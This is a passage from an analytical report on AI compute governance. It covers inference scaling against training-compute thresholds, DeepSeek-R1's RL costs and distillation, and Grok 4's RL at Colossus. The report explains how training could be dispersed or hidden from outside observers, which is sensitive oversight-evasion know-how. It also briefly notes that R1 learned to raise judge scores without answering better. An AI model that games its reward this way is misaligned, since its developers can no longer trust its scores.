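A cleaner comparison comes from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day with weights that anyone can download. Users can set both to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model took about nine times as much training computation, though it activates only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, against 3.6 billion for the smaller one. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

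| Benchmark | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 |

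The small model at high effort easily beats the large one at medium effort on competition mathematics and software repairs. On GPQA Diamond, it beats the large model only when the large model runs at low effort. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, it scores well below the large model at every effort level. When both models run at high effort, the larger one wins on every test in the card except AIME 2025 with tools. Running the small model longer can therefore match the large model at lower effort, but usually not at high effort.

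Ruiloba Portilla used the same pair to compare gains per token. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of gain per token uses only two data points. He suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder tasks, but at one point he also concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on those tasks. The first claim implies the opposite, because the smaller model would fall further behind as both ran longer.

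*Medmarks* (2026), an independent suite of medical tests, found that both gpt-oss models did better at high reasoning effort than at medium. Both also used more tokens on the questions they got wrong. Harder questions may take more reasoning, so this pattern, which the paper calls "overthinking", doesn't show that the extra reasoning made their answers worse.

### Where more tokens stop helping

The best evidence on plateaus comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran models on seven benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a task, far more than most tests allow. Ruiloba Portilla used 1.6 million tokens for the whole of GPQA Diamond, though the two counts aren't exactly comparable because AISI includes the text a model reads as well as what it writes. When a model in AISI's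 tests ran out of space for its working, it replaced earlier steps with a summary and continued.

The results depended heavily on the task. On a hard version of HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and using 600 times more tokens added 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points on average. Scores on FrontierMath rose by a similar amount between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but this was measured on only 12 problems, and results varied widely between models. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

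In half of the main experiment's attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. An attacker looking for a software flaw can easily get this kind of feedback by testing whether an exploit works, but someone who wants reliable medical advice usually can't.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could complete ones that take a person about four hours.

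AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A newer model hasn't necessarily had more training computation, and GPT-5 probably had less than GPT-4.5. So the finding doesn't necessarily support Ruiloba Portilla, even if it means that inference widens the gap between weak and strong models. RL seems to help teach models to use a long token budget well. If so, a developer can move the plateau with post-training, and the amount of computation used in pretraining won't show how far a model's performance can rise.

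Ord's evidence for very large multiples is thin. He cites a chart from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini and scored up to 88%. These are different models, and OpenAI gave o3 more RL, so the chart doesn't show one model improving over the whole range. Ord acknowledged in February 2025 that many techniques plateau, and that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. In October he wrote that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also limits the trade-off between training and test-time compute to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude.

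On this evidence, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could plausibly match one trained with 10²⁵ on tasks with checkable answers. Matching one trained with 10²⁶ would take hundreds of times more inference, which might work for some tasks. The jump to 10²⁷ in Ord's example is still a projection. Reasoning models also use some of this extra inference by default, because they already write far more than models that answer at once.

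By October, Ord's conclusion was close to Ruiloba Portilla's. In February he had warned that inference could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. In the revision he says that inference complicates these thresholds, but that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of computation, because they can run for longer too.

### A few costly queries or millions of users

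The amount of hardware needed depends on how many people want answers. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. The table compares its normal answers with answers that use 10,000 times more inference, assuming that a normal answer has 1,000 tokens and that an H100 runs at 5% utilisation, the low end of the main range that Denain and Wu assume for RL. The table leaves out the extra compute that attention needs over long texts, which could raise the figures in the right-hand column considerably.

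| Demand | Normal answers (1,000 tokens) | 10,000 times more inference (10 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.2 seconds on one chip | 34 minutes on one chip |
| 1,000 answers | 3.4 minutes on one chip | 3 days on eight chips |
| 10 million answers a day | 24 chips | 240,000 chips |

Someone with a thousand important questions could manage with a single server. A company offering the same treatment to millions of users would need a fleet of chips that draws almost 290 MW. It could spread the chips over many sites, but it would still have to buy or rent them, and its customers would know about the service.

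Ord draws the same distinction. If a model reaches a given level through 100 times more inference, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, which limits the model's immediate effect on the economy. Anyone who stole the weights would still have to pay to run the model. The running cost is a much smaller obstacle for someone who wants only a few answers, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Ord therefore expects heavy use of inference to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where even 100,000 times more inference can be affordable.

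Safety tests may not reach those multiples. Lecture slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, put the usual budget for such an evaluation below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, which is also a ratio of 100,000. Noam Brown made a similar case in a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and proposed that developers plot performance against computation instead of reporting a single score.

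### The later case that training rules miss capability

Two papers from 2026 develop Ord's worry into a broader objection to rules based on training. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that capability depends on both a model's weights and how much inference its operator allows. A developer can therefore avoid the stricter rules by keeping the training run below the threshold and running inference for longer. The paper also points out that a safety test at a fixed inference budget can become outdated without any change to the model, because the operator can raise the budget afterwards.

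Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1. This shows that a model below the threshold can match one of the best of its time. It is weaker evidence about test-time compute, since o1 also reasons at length and R1 had its own RL training. Caparelli Piochi also cites smaller models that outperformed models 14 times their size by reasoning for longer. That gap, just over one order of magnitude, is within the range where evidence supports trading training compute for test-time compute.

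An agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, and Caparelli Piochi writes that the combined inference can far exceed the computation used in training. If this refers to single tasks, it is an overstatement. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference, so inference overtakes training only after the model has processed about three times as many tokens as its training set contained. For a model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, that is about 10 trillion. A large service can process that many, but nobody does so on a single task. The largest single attempt that AISI mentions used 1 billion.

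Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026; mostly at Google DeepMind, with the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI) use the term "non-model gains" in *Position* for improvements that don't come from a better base model. These include longer inference, tools and surrounding software, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. Google's Big Sleep, a language model given a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A threshold on training computation doesn't capture these additions.

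For inference alone, they cite a method that let Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3-mini's size or how much training it had, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much training compute the extra inference replaced. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. By Ord's rule, 2.5 times as much inference is equivalent to less than a doubling of training, so the two models were already close.

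Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that base models still set the limit, and concede that many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models become more capable, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the frontier stays where it is. That seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on Ord's largest multiples.

 

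A gain of one order of magnitude is enough if the starting model is free to download and already close to a dangerous level.

All of them would keep some form of training rule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes training thresholds as a useful first screen but insufficient alone, because none of the main regimes imposes a duty on inference. The EU is a partial exception, since Ord notes that its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to account for inference when they assess the risks of models already covered by the strictest rules. Caparelli Piochi would go further and require providers to declare the largest reasoning budget they allow, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses.

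These reforms work best when a known company serves the model from its own infrastructure. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Cloud companies could watch for unusual spikes in inference, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. A group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on eight of its own chips has no provider to make the declaration or keep the logs.

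## DeepSeek-R1: cheap reinforcement learning and synthetic data on an expensive base

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, has disclosed the cost of RL for its reasoning model, R1. It released R1 in January 2025 with weights that anyone can download. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek published the costs eight months later in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported the total as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

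### The cost of each stage

That base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first applied RL directly to it, producing R1-Zero. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in several stages, starting with examples that R1-Zero had helped to write.

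*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper that includes the supplement as an appendix, breaks down the R1 costs. The V3 figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both sets of costs are based on a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800.

| Stage | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,048 | about 54 days | 2,664,000 | $5.3 million |
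| V3 long-context training and post-training | | | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for fine-tuning R1 | | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 | about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total for R1's own stages** | | | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours in all, 19 times the total DeepSeek lists for R1. Press reports were unclear about some of these figures. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* mentions 80 hours on 512 chips, which accounts for only $82,000 of the $294,000 in its headline. DeepSeek spent more than two-thirds of the $294,000 on R1-Zero.

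### Converting the hours to FLOP

With the H800's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and the utilisation range that Denain and Wu assume for RL, R1's own stages come to:

147,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 3 × 10²² to 1 × 10²³ FLOP

Pretraining V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). So R1 added about 5% to its base model's chip-hours but only 1% to 3% to its FLOP.

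The training settings make the low end of that range more likely. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts in total. Generating a token, comparing it with a reference model and training on it together take about 10 FLOP per active parameter. At 5% utilisation, R1-Zero's chip-hours would be enough for about 9,200 tokens per attempt. At 20%, they would be enough for nearly 37,000, but DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates. The finished R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems from 2024. Attention over long texts adds to the FLOP per token, so both token counts should be somewhat lower, but 5% still fits much better than 20%.

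At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the RL cluster drew about 0.6 MW and the V3 cluster about 2.5 MW. Even the V3 cluster, which did most of the computation behind R1, would have fitted in a site far too small to stand out on a satellite image.

DeepSeek also had little need to spread the RL over several sites. Its software loads one model into the chips' memory to generate attempts, then replaces it with what the next phase needs, so the same chips can run each phase in turn. One round of generation produced 8,192 attempts, enough for 16 updates, and a full round took about 18 minutes on average. Sending the whole model to another site at 16 bits per parameter would also have taken about 18 minutes on a 10-gigabit line, or less than two minutes on a 100-gigabit line.

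### What the $294,000 leaves out

The published costs cover only the runs that worked. Before those runs, DeepSeek tested its method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, an older Nvidia type. It tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. It also tried, then abandoned, scoring individual reasoning steps and using a tree search modelled on the Go program AlphaGo. The cost table leaves out all of these experiments, as well as salaries, human annotators and the smaller models that DeepSeek later trained on R1's data.

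The $6 million figure for V3 is just as narrow. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out that it covers chip time for the pretraining run but none of the research behind it, and gives an outside estimate of well above $500 million for DeepSeek's hardware spending over the company's history. Repeating R1 from scratch would cost much closer to that estimate than to $294,000, but someone who already had V3-Base and the published recipe could come close to $294,000.

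V3-Base may have learned partly from the output of other companies' models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### How R1 produced 800,000 examples

R1's training alternated between RL and fine-tuning on text that earlier models had written:

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions several times each. DeepSeek kept answers that were correct and readable, had V3 rewrite them in a clearer style, and used human annotators to check rewritten examples.
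2. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples and trained the result with RL.
3. The resulting model answered a much larger set of questions, again several times each, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. Where a program couldn't check the answer, V3 compared it with a reference solution. This gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning.
4. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, partly reused from V3's training. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection and finished with 1,700 more steps of RL.

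The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. That is 0.03% of V3's pretraining text. At about four bytes per token, it takes up about 17 GB, which would fit on a memory stick. Generating all the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. If those chips ran at 5% to 20% utilisation, they could have generated roughly 3 to 11 times as much text as DeepSeek kept.

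### Distillation against direct RL

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same 800,000 examples, without RL. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. The examples contain whole chains of reasoning, so the smaller models learn from every token, which avoids the scarcity of information that Ord describes in RL.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well with RL alone. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, on R1's examples and another with RL for more than 10,000 steps. The table also shows QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size. Scores are in per cent.

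| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1's data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy beat the RL copy on every benchmark, including by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It almost certainly took less compute too. For a model of this size, two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 1,300 to 2,000 chip-hours at about 35% utilisation, the rate V3's pretraining figures imply, or about 20 to 31 hours on 64 chips. DeepSeek doesn't report how much compute the RL copy took, but if its attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the run needed about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and, at RL's lower utilisation, 12,000 to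 46,000 chip-hours.

DeepSeek tested one RL recipe on one base model, which isn't enough to show that distillation always works better than RL. A better recipe might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek's results on small models were mixed, which suggests that the base model's training matters as well as its size. Early attempts at RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, but Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 RL updates. Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version scored 7.9%.

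The comparison does show where the savings came from. The cheap 32B model needed Alibaba's pretraining, DeepSeek's pretraining of V3-Base, and the RL that turned V3-Base into a teacher. Its maker could download the results of all three. At the distillation site, there would have been only a few dozen chips for an observer to find, and the computation that made the model good would have taken place months earlier in other companies' data centres.

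Developers still work this way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips with software tools. Before any RL, the researchers ran a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 5,000 cases and fine-tuned their models on the 1,198 attempts that succeeded. The same DeepSeek model also helped score the travel plans during RL by converting each one into a form that a program could check. Training the largest model took only 16 chips.

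A model distilled from a fixed teacher normally ends up weaker than the teacher, as happened here. DeepSeek concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL. Distillation would be a bigger problem for monitoring if a model could improve by teaching itself, then repeat the process.

### AlphaGo Zero as a worked example

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, has already done this in the game of Go. For each position, its neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The network's weights start out random, so the program plays at random at first.

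Before each move, the program searches by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions they lead to. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search finds that the second leads to better positions, so it runs 1,120 simulations on that move, 400 on the first and 80 on the third. This step is the amplification, because the program uses more computation to find a better move than the network would have picked by itself.

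The distillation step then adjusts the network's predictions towards the results of the search, which in this example are 25%, 70% and 5%, and towards the winner of the finished game. The network now favours the second move before searching, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

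The program used no human games or stronger teacher, but it needed rules that determined the winner of every game and a search that reliably improved on the network.

### Does the same loop work for language models?

Language models can also be amplified, for example by voting. When R1 answered each AIME question 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score rose from 79.8% to 86.7%. For 90% of the questions, at least one of the 64 answers was right. A developer who keeps the right answers and trains on them can move some of that improvement into the weights, which is roughly what DeepSeek did in making the 800,000 examples. But the model must already have some ability to amplify. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

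V3 and R1 also helped to train each other. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, V3's post-training used 1.5 million examples, and internal variants of R1 supplied the reasoning examples. V3 then rewrote and judged examples for the released version of R1.

But the gains did not build up as they did in Go. Between R1-Zero and R1, DeepSeek twice used a model's output to train a successor. R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and it followed instructions far better. However, its AIME score rose by only 1.9 points, and its scores fell by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. A self-improving loop should work best in mathematics, because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek was partly training for readability and restarted from V3-Base each time, so this was not a clean test of the loop.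 Even so, the results are only weak evidence that gains compound.

DeepSeek's attempt to copy AlphaGo's method more directly failed. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than the possible moves in Go, so the researchers limited how many branches the search could explore, and it got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a model to judge half-finished answers, which the search needed at every step.

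*DeepSearch* (2025) had more success with tree search during RL. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of RL, and improved it faster over 20 hours than DAPO, a common RL method, did. DeepSeek may therefore have given up on a method that only needed more work. But a gain in one small model over 20 hours doesn't show that repeated rounds would keep improving a frontier model.

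Scoring is probably the harder obstacle. R1-Zero learned only from tasks that a program could check. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek had to use another model to score the answers, and it limited that kind of training to the last 400 steps because longer runs taught R1 to get higher scores without answering better. More training on mathematics and programming would not give a developer a reliable way to score an essay or a business plan.

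### The falling cost of generating data

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of each round of such a loop. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the $10,000 of computation behind R1's fine-tuning data would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year later.

DeepSeek's newer models save the most computation on long tasks with many steps, which are also the tasks developers now most want data for. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million-token context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored context. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. R1's attempts never exceeded 65,536 tokens, however, and on short texts the number of active parameters matters more. There V4-Pro, with 49 billion, needs about a third more computation per token than V3 did, while V4-Flash, with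 13 billion, needs about a third of what V3 did.

Leading developers can use the saved compute for more or longer attempts, as they can with better returns to RL. But a developer who only wants to reproduce last year's model has less and less hardware to hide.

### RL at DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek's post-training has grown relative to pretraining since R1's release in early 2025. Its technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with 5.5% for R1. If DeepSeek measured the V3.2 share against V3's original pretraining run, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 chip-hours, 1.8 times R1's total.

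The base has grown as well. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek says it pretrained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so its pretraining compute comes to at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3's.

In V4's post-training, distillation becomes the main way of assembling the model. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for different fields, each with fine-tuning and RL. There are more than ten of them, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes. DeepSeek then distils the specialists into a single student model, which writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions for them.

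DeepSeek's description leaves unclear how much computation the specialists took. If each needed as much as R1, ten would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, more than half of what V3 took. The specialists don't need to exchange weights or gradients during training, so a developer could train each in a different city, on a cluster the size of R1's, and bring them together only for the final distillation.

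## Grok 4: reinforcement learning on a pretraining scale in one large site

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran the RL for its Grok 4 model in one of the largest data centres in the world, whereas a developer could train specialists like DeepSeek's in ten different cities. xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (9 July 2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI extended its checkable training tasks from mainly mathematics and code to many other fields, and used more than ten times as much computation as before. xAI also says new infrastructure and algorithms made the training six times more efficient.

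Only a month earlier, Patel and AJ (2025) had written in the SemiAnalysis article *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that companies generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. Patel and AJ expected RL to use tens of thousands of chips that year.

### How much of the training was RL?

xAI gave no FLOP figure for either stage, and outlets differ on what grew tenfold. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, applies the figure to RL alone, comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applies it to the whole of training, and notes that xAI had not published a model card. R&D World quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", after one tenfold increase for Grok 3 and another for Grok 4.

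Palazzolo's reading fits the rest of xAI's account best. The opening slide of the launch event showed Grok 4 with as much pretraining as Grok 3, and with RL on the same scale as pretraining. If RL grew tenfold to reach that level, Grok 3's RL was about 10% of its pretraining. According to the table based on Ord's argument, raising RL from 10% to 100% of pretraining multiplies total training by only 1.8, far less than the tenfold growth Musk described.

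Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, also claimed that Grok 4 had received ten times more RL computation than any rival model. Nobody outside the companies could check this, because xAI's main rivals hadn't published their totals.

"Pretraining scale" could mean equal chip-hours or equal FLOP. At the midpoints of the ranges Denain and Wu assume, RL would use half as many FLOP as pretraining in the same number of chip-hours.

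### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and in July 2026 it still listed this as the largest known training run. It also estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Those chip-hours equal about 51 days with all 200,000 chips in use. Epoch AI derived the chip-hours from what was known about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant, but gives no range.

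A comparison of the two estimates gives some idea of that uncertainty. At full speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield:

246 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips would have needed to average 57% utilisation. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% for pretraining and a lower range for RL. If xAI divided the hours equally between the two stages, those ranges give 0.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so training at that precision would need only 29% utilisation to reach the higher figure. xAI did not mention precision in its launch post.

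All of these totals are far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the lowest is slightly below California's threshold of 10²⁶. An outsider could therefore be unsure whether even a run this large and well known exceeded California's threshold.

### Why keep RL in a large cluster?

The simplest reason for running Grok 4's RL at one large site is that xAI had already built Colossus to train large models, and leaving it idle during RL would have wasted most of its cost. For a company with different hardware, avoiding idle chips can mean spreading the work out. Patel and AJ report that at least one AI company generates synthetic data on chips it bought to serve customers at peak times, which would otherwise be idle for part of the day.

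Fast links also shorten weight synchronisation. *LlamaRL* (2025), Meta's RL system, sends weights directly between chips' memories and can update models of several terabytes across thousands of chips in about 2 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending the weights of models with up to a trillion parameters from 256 training chips to 128 generating chips in 1.3 seconds. *Laminar* (2025) reports that passing the weights through shared storage over an ordinary network adds 10 to 20 seconds.

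The table compares these times with the 50.8-minute step of *Frontis-MA1* and with a 30-second generation phase, about the shortest that Gholipour and colleagues measured. The systems moved models of different sizes, so the times are only roughly comparable. The 100-gigabit line is a calculation for one copy of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter.

| Method of transfer | Time | Share of a 50.8-minute step | Share of a 30-second generation phase |
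|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, *fabric-lib* | 1.3 seconds | 0.04% | 4% |
| Direct, *LlamaRL* | about 2 seconds | 0.07% | 7% |
| Shared storage, *Laminar* | 10 to 20 seconds | 0.3% to 0.7% | 33% to 67% |
| 100-gigabit line to another site | 80 seconds | 2.6% | 270% |

For long tasks, then, the fast network saves very little time. Poor software can add more delay than distance does. Meta's engineers estimate that an older system would take over 900 seconds to update a model with 405 billion parameters, and they attribute this to the way it reloads the weights, not the speed of the links between machines.

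Asynchronous RL also makes slow transfers less of a problem. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that lets the chips generating attempts use different versions of the model at the same time. Its developers used it on thousands of chips to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with about 500 billion parameters. They wanted to avoid waiting for the longest attempts to finish, but allowing older versions should also help a distant site that receives its weights late.

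### One scheduler for both jobs

A stronger reason to concentrate RL is that the numbers of chips needed for generation and training keep changing. *BiDiRL* (Tan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that any fixed division leaves chips idle. In long reasoning tasks, the training chips wait for attempts to be generated. In tasks with short answers but large inputs, such as images, the generating chips can end up waiting for training to finish. The paper's system lets whichever group is busier borrow chips from the other. On clusters of up to 32 chips, it completed RL training up to 1.94 times as fast as existing systems.

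Alibaba uses the same idea on a much larger model. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes RL on software projects that can take hours per attempt. At first, most of the chips generate attempts. As attempts finish, the scheduler moves groups of chips to training and sends the unfinished attempts' requests to the chips still generating. Each group that switches copies the current weights from a core group, joins the batch in progress and adds its gradients to the common update. In the reported configurations, this was 1.38 to 1.78 times as fast as a fixed division of the same number of chips. Alibaba used the system on Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and raised its score on a test of building software repositories from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps.

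Chips in another city could not easily switch roles in this way. To train the model together, the sites would have to exchange gradients at every update, and the 16-bit gradients of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model would take more than six minutes to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second line. A distant site can generate attempts without exchanging gradients, but it then can't switch to training when there are few attempts left to generate.

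Moving chips between jobs is not always worthwhile, even inside one building. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that rebuilding the inference software and restarting the training job can take minutes. Tan and colleagues avoid most of that delay by loading both the inference and training software at the start and keeping one inactive.

### Could xAI have spread the work out?

None of these arguments makes a single site technically necessary. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that in pretraining, the failure of one chip can force 100,000 others to restart from a saved copy. One slow chip also holds back all the rest. When a chip generating attempts in RL fails, it usually loses only the attempts it was working on. Patel and AJ write that RL "does not need to be in the same location", though they thought it was still unclear how far developers could decentralise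 it. RL for the coding model Composer 2 later ran across three regions.

A rough calculation suggests that dispersing Grok 4's RL would have left xAI needing a main site, but a far smaller one than Colossus. If RL took half of Epoch AI's 246 million chip-hours, and xAI had been willing to let it run for 100 days, it would have needed about 51,000 chips. Generation took 50% to 76% of the chip time in the workloads of Gholipour and colleagues. At that share, 26,000 to 39,000 of the chips could have been elsewhere, in five to eight sites of about 5,000 chips and 6 MW each. The main site would still have needed 12,000 to 26,000 chips and 15 to 31 MW for training. This split is only illustrative, because those workloads were much smaller than Grok 4's.

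Dispersing the RL across several sites would have made it less efficient. If xAI had lost as much speed as the fixed divisions did in Alibaba's tests, the RL would have taken 38% to 78% more chip time, or roughly $90 million to $190 million at the hourly cost in Epoch AI's estimate. That probably overstates the loss, since a developer can give idle chips at a distant site other work, such as serving customers. A company with no reason to hide would still not choose to disperse its training, but a government that wanted a secret model might accept the extra cost.

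### What outsiders knew about Colossus

Colossus was public knowledge well before Grok 4 appeared. Accounts from February 2025, five months before the launch, put it at more than 150,000 chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis that September, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, totalling about 300 MW. That is twice the power of the Meta site described earlier. They called Colossus the largest fully operational single cluster outside Google.

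xAI built the first version in only 122 days, so an observer who checked satellite images once a year could have missed the whole construction period. The site's power supply left other traces. According to Epoch AI, Colossus ran mainly on mobile gas turbines while xAI trained Grok 4. Such turbines make a developer less dependent on the local grid, but they are visible from the air and normally need permits.

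None of this would have shown an observer what the chips were doing. In a year, 200,000 chips provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 14% of that. Someone who assumed that the whole site was used for one model all year would have overestimated the run's chip-hours by a factor of seven.

The change from pretraining to RL was also hard to see from outside, because both stages could use the same buildings and chips. If the chips used for training and generation shared a power supply, the steadier load from generation would probably have masked part of the regular rise and fall in the training chips' power use. An observer could have known by early 2025 that xAI was able to train a model of this size, but the roughly tenfold increase in RL became known only when xAI announced it.

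### OpenAI's largest RL run in 2026

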